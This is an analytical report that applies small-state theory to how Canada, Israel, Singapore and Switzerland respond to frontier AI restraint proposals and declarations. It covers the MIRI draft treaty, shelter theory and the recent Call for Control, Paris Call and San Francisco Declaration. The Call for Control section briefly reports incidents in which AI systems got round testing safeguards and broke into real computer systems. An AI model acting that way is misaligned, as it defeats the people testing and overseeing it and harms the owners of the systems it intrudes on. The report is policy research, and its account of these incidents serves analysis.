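# Small-state theory and the choices of Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland on frontier AI agreements

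## Small states and what an AI restraint agreement would ask of them

Small-state theory, a part of international relations, studies how weaker states find security, wealth and influence among stronger ones. It applies to most countries, since more than half the members of the United Nations have fewer than ten million people, as Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017) point out in *Small State Foreign Policy*. The field developed around questions of alliance, trade and international organisation, which frontier AI now raises again. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them.

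Some researchers want a restraint agreement, an international agreement to limit frontier AI development and verify that the limits hold. Most of the states that joined would have no frontier developer of their own to restrain, and Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland have none. Each would have to decide whether to sign early, wait, or mediate between the larger powers. The predictions of small-state theory about that decision depend on what makes a state small and what the agreement would require of it.

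### What makes a state small

The simplest way to define a small state is by its resources, usually its population. According to Thorhallsson and Steinsson, most academic definitions set the ceiling at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, though some go up to 30 million. International organisations set it far lower. Long (2022) notes in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* that the World Bank's Small States Forum and the Commonwealth both use 1.5 million but include some larger members.

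A population cutoff is clear but arbitrary for states near it. David Vital, an early theorist of small states, set the cutoff for developed countries at ten million people. Israel recently reached about ten million, but its foreign policy did not change as a result. Thorhallsson's broader framework includes other kinds of size, such as military and administrative capability, how outsiders perceive the state, and the ambitions of its elites. This helps describe a country like Israel, whose army is large for its population, but there is no obvious way to combine the measures.

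Keohane (1969), in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas*, proposed classifying states by whether they can affect the international system rather than by what they own. In Long's summary, great powers are "system-determining" and small states are "system ineffectual". Long objects to a belief that often accompanied this test, that states without systemic influence care mainly about their own neighbourhood. Small island states can do little about climate change alone, yet it threatens their existence. Frontier AI looks similar, because the Swiss or Singaporean government has almost no say over how an American or Chinese company trains a model but would still have to live with the results.

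Long prefers to define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship, a relational definition he takes from Archer, Bailes and Wivel. By this definition, New Zealand is small when it deals with great powers but large when it deals with its Pacific island neighbours. Long had gone further in an earlier article, *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (2017), urging scholars to drop "small state" as an analytical category because half a century of argument had produced little agreement on its definition. A drawback of the relational definition is that it yields no fixed list of small states, so findings apply to relationships rather than to countries.

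On Long's view, a small state is the weaker party in a lasting unequal relationship, whatever its population or income. This definition raises questions that can be answered for a particular issue: how far the small state's wishes diverge from the great power's current policy, how much the great power's policymakers care about the issue, and whether they agree among themselves. A Canadian government that wanted restraint would thus study opinion in Washington before it studied its own population statistics. This seems the most useful of the definitions for AI, because the gap in capability between the two leading countries and everyone else is much wider than the gap in wealth.

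### Canada as a middle power

Canada, with some 41 million people, is too populous to count as a small state by any population test. It belongs to the G7, and Long lists it with the United States, the European Union and Japan in "the Quad", one of several groupings of large states that try to control the international agenda. Singapore and Switzerland, by contrast, belonged to the "Small Five", a self-described group of small states that called for reform of the UN Security Council. Singapore also founded the UN Forum on Small States in 1992.

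Diplomats and scholars usually call Canada a middle power, meaning a state below the great powers with enough resources and diplomatic reach to organise coalitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars disagree on the definition, variously using material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a state describes itself. For AI, the paper uses a narrower definition: a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. All four countries plausibly fit this definition, so the label does little to distinguish them.

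Small-state theory still covers Canada in one relationship, with the United States. Long makes a parallel argument about Mexico, which is plainly the weaker party when it deals with Washington, even though it would be odd to call a country of 113 million people with the world's eleventh-largest economy small. Canada has the same neighbour and far fewer people, so the parts of the theory about dependence on a stronger state should apply to it in full. The parts that rest on a thin diplomatic service or a tiny home market should apply much less.

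### The four countries

The figures below are rounded and refer to 2024, so they show scale rather than the latest reading.

| | Population | GDP (US$) | Main security tie | Trade exposure to the US and China | Part in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 41 million | 2.2 trillion | United States, through NATO and the joint air-defence command NORAD | About three-quarters of goods exports go to the US, about 4% to China | Home of Cohere, which trains general-purpose models below the frontier |
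| Israel | 10 million | 0.5 trillion | United States, through military aid, without a mutual defence treaty | The US is the largest export market; China is a leading source of imports | Chip and network design, including a large Nvidia research operation |
| Singapore | 6 million | 0.5 trillion | No treaty ally; close defence partnership with the US | China is the largest partner in goods; the US is among the top three | Regional data-centre hub and host of AI safety talks |
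| Switzerland | 9 million | 0.9 trillion | Neutral, with no ally | The EU comes first; excluding gold, the US takes under a fifth of goods exports and China about a twentieth | Public supercomputing and university research |

Canada and Israel rely on the United States for security, and Canada also sells most of its exports there. Singapore has much at stake with both the United States and China. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that Singapore has more than 70 data centres and attracts investment from Nvidia and Google as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The commentary lists Switzerland's strengths as its universities, its pharmaceutical companies and Alps, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. These assets matter because a restraint agreement would cover chips and laboratories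 as well as frontier AI companies.

### The MIRI draft

No restraint agreement of this kind is in force, so its terms have to come from a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published on 18 November 2025, is a draft in treaty language. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

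The core of the proposed agreement is a limit on training, the computation that produces a model. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Parties would also ban further training of existing models if it used more than 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues were writing, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

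To enforce a limit on computation, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips, cost around $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold follows from the agreement's training limits. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster just under the threshold would therefore need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the reporting rule applies, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is banned.

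Limits on hardware would become less effective if research continued as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7×10²⁵ at the start. The most contentious part of the draft therefore restricts research itself. It covers better methods for training general-purpose systems, techniques for spreading training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more capable AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

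Verification would combine several methods, because the parties would not trust one another. Inspectors stationed in data centres could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of declared computations to check that the results match. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Any party could also request a challenge inspection at short notice, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles.

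An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with only two members, the United States and China. Its proactive decisions would need consensus. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, approve challenge inspections and set the budget, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could choose other states to attend its deliberations, and every party would send a representative to the division that classifies research. Scher and colleagues expect the Council may expand to include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands would have a good claim because its company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require. None of the four countries in this report seems to have as good a claim.

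MIRI, the research group that proposed the draft, has a firm view of the danger and concedes in the text that the political will to adopt it does not exist. It outlines a gradual route in which the United States and China first exchange information, then test verification together, then make binding commitments, with other countries joining towards the end. Other proposals start with a coalition of middle powers instead. Still, the draft is specific enough to show which burdens would fall on a small state.

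### What it would ask of a state without frontier models

MIRI's draft agreement could restrict even a country that trains no frontier models, because its ceiling on training computation is far below the frontier. Schwab and colleagues treat Canada as having no frontier developer because the estimated computation used to train Cohere's models is below the threshold in California law, 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's ceiling is a hundred times lower, so Canada would have to forbid some models that fall well below California's threshold.

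The hardware rules reach further. Scher and colleagues count every supercomputer as a covered cluster, which would include Switzerland's Alps and Singapore's two national machines, along with any commercial data centre that holds more than a handful of AI chips. Universities could keep using these machines, but a Swiss university that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would need written approval, given on the premises, from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Canada, a NATO member, would have to admit Chinese inspectors to facilities on its territory. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, which would presumably matter more to Israel than to most states. Israel has also stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which much of the draft is modelled.

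The research restrictions would affect some states more than others. A ban on designing more efficient AI chips would have little effect on Singapore but would prohibit work that Israeli engineers do for a living. Every party would also need new criminal or administrative law, an agency to track researchers, and officials able to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation within five days. Thorhallsson and Steinsson stress that diplomacy takes a larger share of a small state's resources, because a small administration cannot keep specialists on every subject. Canada and Switzerland could surely staff such an agency, but many of the poorer states that an agreement would eventually need would find it hard to do so.

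In return for these burdens, parties could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would carry a presumption of refusal. Scher and colleagues add that parties could, if necessary, stop outsiders from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. RSIS quotes a developer in Singapore's region who already worries about this: "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" The United States already organises advanced AI supply chains with selected partners through Pax Silica, its December 2025 initiative. Under the MIRI draft, a state that stayed out would lose access to both great powers' suppliers. An outsider that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack.

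Under the agreement MIRI describes, a state would also have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and cooperate during that time while the other states make sure it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence.

The ban in the MIRI draft would bind the United States and China exactly as it binds Switzerland, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The Council's members would even pay the regular budget. Thorhallsson and Steinsson write that small states prefer multilateral organisations because these constrain large states and narrow differences in power. The MIRI draft would constrain large states but would not narrow the difference in power. If algorithms improved despite the ban, a body in which none of the four has a vote would have to lower the thresholds, and the rules would cover more and more ordinary computing.

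### Five mechanisms and what they predict

Scholars have described five ways a state in this position may behave. Some of the predictions conflict, so the record of the four governments can help test them. For instance, if the United States led an agreement that China rejected, a state seeking shelter would sign, while a hedging state would delay.

1. Shelter: a small state gives up some autonomy in return for protection by a stronger state, its patron. Prediction: each government that has a patron signs soon after the patron does, and stays out for as long as the patron stays out.
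2. Binding rules: small states favour obligations in international law because these constrain the strong as well as the weak. Prediction: the four governments push for treaty limits over voluntary pledges, and for a vote in the body that applies them.
3. Free-riding: a state that will enjoy the benefits of restraint whether or not it pays has a reason to leave the cost to others. Prediction: the four endorse restraint in declarations but commit little money, few inspectors and no domestic limits of their own.
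4. Hedging: a state that cannot tell which great power will prevail keeps up useful ties with both. Prediction: governments with large stakes in both powers take part in American and Chinese AI initiatives alike, and avoid any restraint agreement that only one of the two supports.
5. Brokering: a state can gain influence by connecting parties that do not deal easily with each other. Prediction: would-be brokers offer a venue, mediators or technical help with verification, and put off joining any camp whose membership would cost them the other side's trust.

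## What the four governments have signed since 2023

The five predictions concern a restraint agreement, which no government has yet had the chance to sign. The closest evidence is ten international texts on AI, dating from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 to the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. Only one is a treaty, and none limits how much computation a company may use to train a model. Still, each government had to choose whom to sign with and, several times, whether to sign without the United States.

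### Ten texts in three years

"Yes" in the table means a government signed or endorsed the text. For the three texts of autumn 2026, "no" means the government was not on the first published list. A low cost means signatories only made a statement. A medium cost means they also took on follow-up work or sided openly with one great power, and a high cost means they would have to change their own laws.

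| Text | Leader | Legal force | US / China | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK | None | Yes / Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | None | Yes / No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Low |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | None | Yes / No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
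| Council of Europe AI convention, open since September 2024 | Council of Europe | Binding on states that ratify | Yes / No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | High after ratification |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | None | No / Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | US | None | Yes / No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Medium |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | None | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Low |
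| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | None | No / No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Low |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France | None | No / No | Yes | No | No | No | Low to medium |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | US | None | Yes / No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Medium |

At first the four governments signed almost every agreement. At Bletchley, all four joined the United States and China in agreeing that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Israel and Switzerland did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which came from a session the hosts had limited to the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. Both signed the ministers' statement the next day, in which governments said they would work to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe.

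The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the ten agreements that can create legal duties. Israel and the United States signed it on the day it opened for signature. Canada followed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. Singapore did not sign, but unlike Canada and Israel it had taken no part in the negotiations.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced the first clear split. Canada, Singapore and Switzerland signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did China. Israel did not sign, and the United States and Britain declined to. A year later, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*, which does not name them. Switzerland probably endorsed it, since President Parmelin attended the summit and has promised continuity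 between it and the summit Switzerland will host in 2027. Because so many endorsed the declaration, an endorsement by any of the four governments would be weak evidence of its position.

The United States started Pax Silica with six close allies, including Israel and Singapore, and a non-binding founding declaration, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*. The drawback for a signatory is mainly political, because signing publicly aligns it with the United States. In the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces, members recall President Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy".

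By June 2026 Pax Silica had grown well beyond its founders. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 countries and the EU as members, but not Canada or Switzerland. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and reports criticism that the initiative leaves out Canada, so Canada's absence is a little more certain than Switzerland's. Bean adds that 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. At least nine of them must have been non-members, so a government can work with Pax Silica without belonging to it.

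Leaving New Delhi aside, Israel signed only texts that the United States also signed. Canada signed three texts without the United States, Singapore two and Switzerland one. Israel's pattern could be a coincidence, because the sample is only nine texts and the pattern rests on just three that Israel did not sign.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories start from recent incidents in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They then make three requests, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) prints in full:

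1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

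The Call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but no signatory undertakes to pass a law making testing compulsory. The third request is worded just as carefully, because a government can explore an institution for years without creating one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets up no agency, specifies no thresholds and leaves these details to later negotiation.

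The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the signatories also do not ask for a slowdown. The omission looks deliberate, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly favoured slower development only days earlier. The Call differs most clearly from the MIRI draft in how it treats thresholds, since a model that crossed one would lead to a meeting, whereas the MIRI draft makes a training run above its ceiling illegal.

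Signing the Call is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept limits on AI development. It is better evidence that the government would accept an international body with some role in verification, which a restraint agreement would need.

According to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, Støre told the Wall Street Journal that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had answered his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in. Carney had already proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, so the Call fitted his position. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a more general reason, writing that the risks of AI cross borders, so safeguards against them require international cooperation. He also wanted practical ways to bring in more countries.

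Signing carried some diplomatic risk. The day after the launch, according to reporter.gr, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. A day later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new structures of global governance. Canada and Singapore had signed a proposal for exploring such a structure. But neither had agreed to do anything that Washington could easily punish, and 18 other countries had also signed.

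### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France held a video meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, as did four civil-society organisations. All the states except France were already on the launch list of the Call for Control.

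The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the models. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and risk assessments.

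The second commitment concerns responsibility. Signatories promise strict compliance, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and they accept independent third-party evaluation. In a country that has set no demanding standards, companies have little to comply with. Global News reports that the signatories also want legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

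The third commitment is to share information, with early-warning systems for what Global News quotes as "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The companies made more concrete commitments than the governments did. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The shutdown promise goes further than anything in the Call for Control, but it applies only after a system has gone wrong and does not limit the scale of training.

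Critics focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call for lacking effective enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that the call would fail without regulators to follow it up. This criticism seems right, but the call is also weakened by who is missing. According to BetaKit, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

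The Paris Call could be slightly more burdensome for Canada than the Call for Control, because a Canadian company, Cohere, is a party to it. Shortly before signing, Carney announced a federal investment of $1.6 billion in Cohere, so his government now has money in a firm whose compliance it has promised to oversee. The investment could make that oversight more serious or more lenient.

Global News names Japan among the initial endorsers, but Japan is not on the official list. Japan most likely attended without signing. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which draws on the French president's office, lists leaders from eight countries at the meeting (Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Britain, Bahrain and Sierra Leone) and gives the same six signatories as the Canadian government. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* also lists Japan's prime minister as attending,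 along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are not listed among the participants, so they may be missing from the list of signatories only because they were not at the meeting.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days later, the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration, which came out of a meeting of that group. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They worry chiefly that outsiders will steal, disrupt or control the technology, whereas the signatories of the Call for Control worry about what the models themselves might do.

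The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, and they define two things they will protect together (full wording in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials and knowledge in AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, transport, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend. The signatories also refer to economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", which are standard American terms for Chinese conduct, without naming China.

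In practice, the signatories commit to setting up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience. The signatories also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. That could become costly for a country that trades heavily with China, though the declaration doesn't require any of them to adopt new export controls.

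The text uses "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that the two terms mean the same thing to some participants. Evidently some governments were willing to sign but did not want to adopt Washington's vocabulary.

Israel's government welcomed the declaration warmly. Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, said technological sovereignty comes from deep alliances rather than isolation (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). He expected Israel to contribute its experience in defence and cybersecurity and to take a leading part in protecting computing and energy infrastructure.

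### Who signed what at launch

Each of the four countries has a different position on the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration. The grid also shows some of the other governments in each position.

| | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | Did not sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Call for Control | Singapore; also Australia and the UAE | Canada; also 16 others, including Finland, Norway and Germany |
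| Did not sign it | Israel; also the US, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and Qatar | Switzerland; also China and France |

The texts of the Call and Pax Silica do not conflict, so the grid does not show that Canada supports restraint and Israel opposes it. A government can want independent testing of frontier models and also want to keep chip designs from being stolen, and a restraint agreement would need secure supply chains. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call, eight were on The National's list of Pax Silica members in June, including Finland and Norway, which wrote the Call.

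The two texts also differ in who could sign them. Any country's leader may endorse the Call for Control, as its organisers have said publicly. The San Francisco Declaration was for Pax Silica members, and Canada was not one. Canada's absence from the declaration is therefore evidence of American choices at least as much as Canadian ones, and Switzerland's may be too.

That leaves fewer informative choices than appear in the grid. Canada chose to sign the Call. Singapore chose to sign both texts, as did Australia and the UAE, so its position is less unusual than it might look. Israel and Switzerland could have signed the Call but were not on the launch list. Of the four cases, Switzerland's absence is the hardest to interpret.

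### Later signatures and missing names

The launch list of the Call for Control is well established. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, counting Finland's president and prime minister separately and including the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted the 21 national leaders as 21 countries, although two of them are Finnish.

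Interest spread during the following month. On 28 October Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on the Call, and leaders from 31 countries took part, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Romania sent its foreign minister, although it had not been on the launch list. The countries that attended did not necessarily endorse the Call. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states would next discuss possible international mechanisms. It is unclear whether Israel or Switzerland attended or has since endorsed the Call.

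Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco text in the following week, Anews reported, citing the Financial Times. If they did, Germany and the Netherlands would have signed both texts, as Singapore has, and doing so would start to look like the normal choice for an American partner. Helberg's list did not include Canada or Switzerland.

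These additions show that a first list of signatories may not be final, and that it does not distinguish governments that refused to sign from those that needed another week. Finland, Norway, Germany and the Netherlands were Pax Silica members in June but were missing from the San Francisco signatories on 15 November, and for at least two of them the reason seems to have been timing. France did not sign the Call for Control in September, but seven weeks later it led a declaration that endorsed the call's aims.

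Switzerland may have been slow for a constitutional reason. Its seven-member government decides collectively, and its president, who serves for one year, cannot commit the country alone, so no Swiss leader could properly have answered Støre in ten minutes. Switzerland also has a diplomatic reason to hold back. It will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, and a host may prefer not to take a side beforehand.

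The Swiss government's domestic position was also unsettled. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that in November the government rejected one parliamentary motion on severe AI risks, while cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that it is ready to accept others.

The evidence that Israel chose deliberately is stronger, though still circumstantial. Israel did not sign the Paris statement in 2025, or the Call for Control or the Paris Call in 2026, and neither did the United States. One missing signature could be an oversight or a scheduling problem, but three that match American absences are harder to explain that way. The Call remains open for endorsement, and the pattern would break if Israel endorsed it while the United States still opposed it.

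## Shelter theory and dependence on a stronger state

Israel has signed only the AI texts that the United States also signs, as shelter theory predicts for a dependent state. Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, developed the theory with several co-authors to explain what small states get from stronger ones and what they give up in return. For AI, the case for following a patron depends largely on whether the patron can offer something the small state cannot replace, and whether following its lead makes the small state more likely to keep receiving it.

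### Three kinds of shelter

Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, start from the weaknesses that come with small size. A small state cannot field a large army or sustain a long war. Its home market is narrow and its economy relies on a few industries, so a fall in world demand hurts it more. It also has too few people to train specialists in every field. Larger states and international organisations can make up for these weaknesses by providing shelter:

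- Political shelter is military and diplomatic backing. It includes the protection a state gets from international rules that make aggression costly.
- Economic shelter can be aid, investment, cheap loans, a currency union or favourable access to a larger market.
- Societal shelter is the flow of people, education and ideas from abroad, without which a small society risks stagnation.

Small states want shelter because it makes a crisis less likely, absorbs some of the shock when one happens, and helps with recovery afterwards.

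A small state that relies on a patron or an organisation for shelter loses some autonomy. A patron can attach conditions, interfere in domestic politics, or expect support for policies that the small state's own citizens dislike. Membership of an organisation also takes up the time of officials whom a small administration can hardly spare. Thorhallsson and Steinsson call a relationship shelter only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and they note that small states have often left or renegotiated relationships that no longer benefited them overall.

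Conventional alliance theory explains alignment mostly by threat. A state either joins others against a dangerous power (balancing) or sides with that power (bandwagoning). *Alliance theory and alliance 'shelter'* (Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson, 2016) argues that this misses much of what small states want, and lists six differences between shelter theory and alliance theory. In shelter theory, small states are a different kind of unit from large ones, and domestic needs shape their alignments as much as foreign threats do. Small states also gain disproportionately from international cooperation, need economic and societal help as well as military protection, depend on social and cultural ties that alliance theory neglects, and may give up a great deal in return. Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson checked the argument against Armenia, Cuba and Singapore, and concluded that shelter explained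 these states' alliances better than the traditional theory did. They called this a plausibility probe, meaning a preliminary check rather than a full test.

Domestic needs are the part of shelter theory that matters most for AI. Under the theory, a government might follow US AI policy because its banks and hospitals run on American technology, even if it does not fear China at all.

### Iceland's two shocks

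Iceland is the founding case of shelter theory. It has no army, and American forces were stationed there for most of the period from 1941 to 2006. The United States gave it military, diplomatic and economic support, while the other Nordic countries supplied much of its societal shelter.

The United States decided to close its military base in Iceland. According to *A Small State Seeking Shelter* (2012), the Icelandic government vehemently opposed the closure and never dropped its position that the country needed an American military presence. Negotiations deadlocked, and the base closed in 2006.

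Two years later, in October 2008, Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of one another. The US Federal Reserve had opened emergency dollar credit lines for Denmark, Norway and Sweden that September, but it did not open one for Iceland. *A small state in world politics* (Thorhallsson, 2018) says the United States deserted Iceland twice, first over the base and then by refusing help after the collapse. The International Monetary Fund and the Nordic countries eventually lent Iceland money.

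Thorhallsson and Steinsson compare Iceland with Ireland, which also had a banking crisis but belonged to the EU, used the euro and got help sooner. This supports their claim that shelter matters during a crisis, though it doesn't show that Ireland fared better overall. Ireland's European lenders pressed it to protect holders of senior bank debt, while Iceland let foreign creditors take large losses and let its currency fall, which helped its exporters.

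Iceland's next steps are more instructive for AI. It made new security arrangements with neighbouring states, applied to join the EU, and became the first European country to sign a free-trade agreement with China. It stayed in NATO but no longer assumed that one patron would be enough. Under shelter theory, a small state may therefore follow a patron it can rely on, or look for others when it can't rely on the one it has.

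### What critics say the theory leaves out

*Small states shelter diplomacy*, an article on the alliance choices of small states, calls shelter theory promising but underdeveloped, little tested and poorly connected to research on alliances and bargaining. That research has long distinguished two dangers for a weaker ally: entrapment, in which the patron drags it into a quarrel that is not its own, and abandonment, in which the patron fails to help when needed. Shelter theorists list both among the drawbacks of dependence but give no clear rule for which a government will fear more. Without such a rule, it is hard to predict whether a government will stay close to its patron for fear of abandonment or keep its distance for fear of entrapment.

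The definition of shelter also makes the theory hard to test. If a relationship counts as shelter only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, then either staying or leaving confirms the theory. Evidence can count against it only if researchers measure the benefits before looking at what the state did.

Other scholars point out that states with similar needs behave differently. Gvalia and colleagues interviewed foreign-policy officials in Georgia for *Thinking outside the bloc* (2013) and found that the elite's ideas about the country's identity explained its policy better than outside pressures did. Georgia defied a threatening neighbour when most theories would have predicted that it would give way. Gigleux (2016) makes a related argument about a state's idea of the role it should play abroad. Switzerland's role as a neutral host might explain its conduct better than dependence on any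 patron does.

In *Why shelter theory matters*, Wivel and Ingebritsen defend shelter theory as finer-grained than balance-of-power theory. This seems right, since shelter theory covers markets and universities as well as armies. But it allows for so many kinds of shelter and so many possible providers that it is also easy to fit to events after they have happened.

### What shelter means in AI

Each kind of shelter has a counterpart in AI, and the need for it changes as a crisis develops.

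| | Before a crisis | During a crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Dependable supplies of AI chips and access to frontier models | Continued access when supply runs short | Investment and replacement equipment |
| Political | Early use of the best models to find and fix weak software | Intelligence and experts to help stop an AI-enabled cyberattack | Help in identifying the attacker, and diplomatic support |
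| Societal | Visas, university places and joint research | Direct contact with researchers who understand the system involved | Shared findings about what went wrong |

A patron that supplies access to frontier models has a kind of leverage that a supplier of chips does not. A country that has bought chips can keep using them after the seller cuts off new supplies. A company usually runs its frontier model on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet, so it can cut them off within hours.

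Access to the strongest models is also a form of political shelter, because these models can find software flaws that attackers could exploit. A country without access has to defend itself with weaker tools. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began giving selected organisations access to a model called Mythos so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access through this programme, Project Glasswing, by June.

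### What Pax Silica offers and asks

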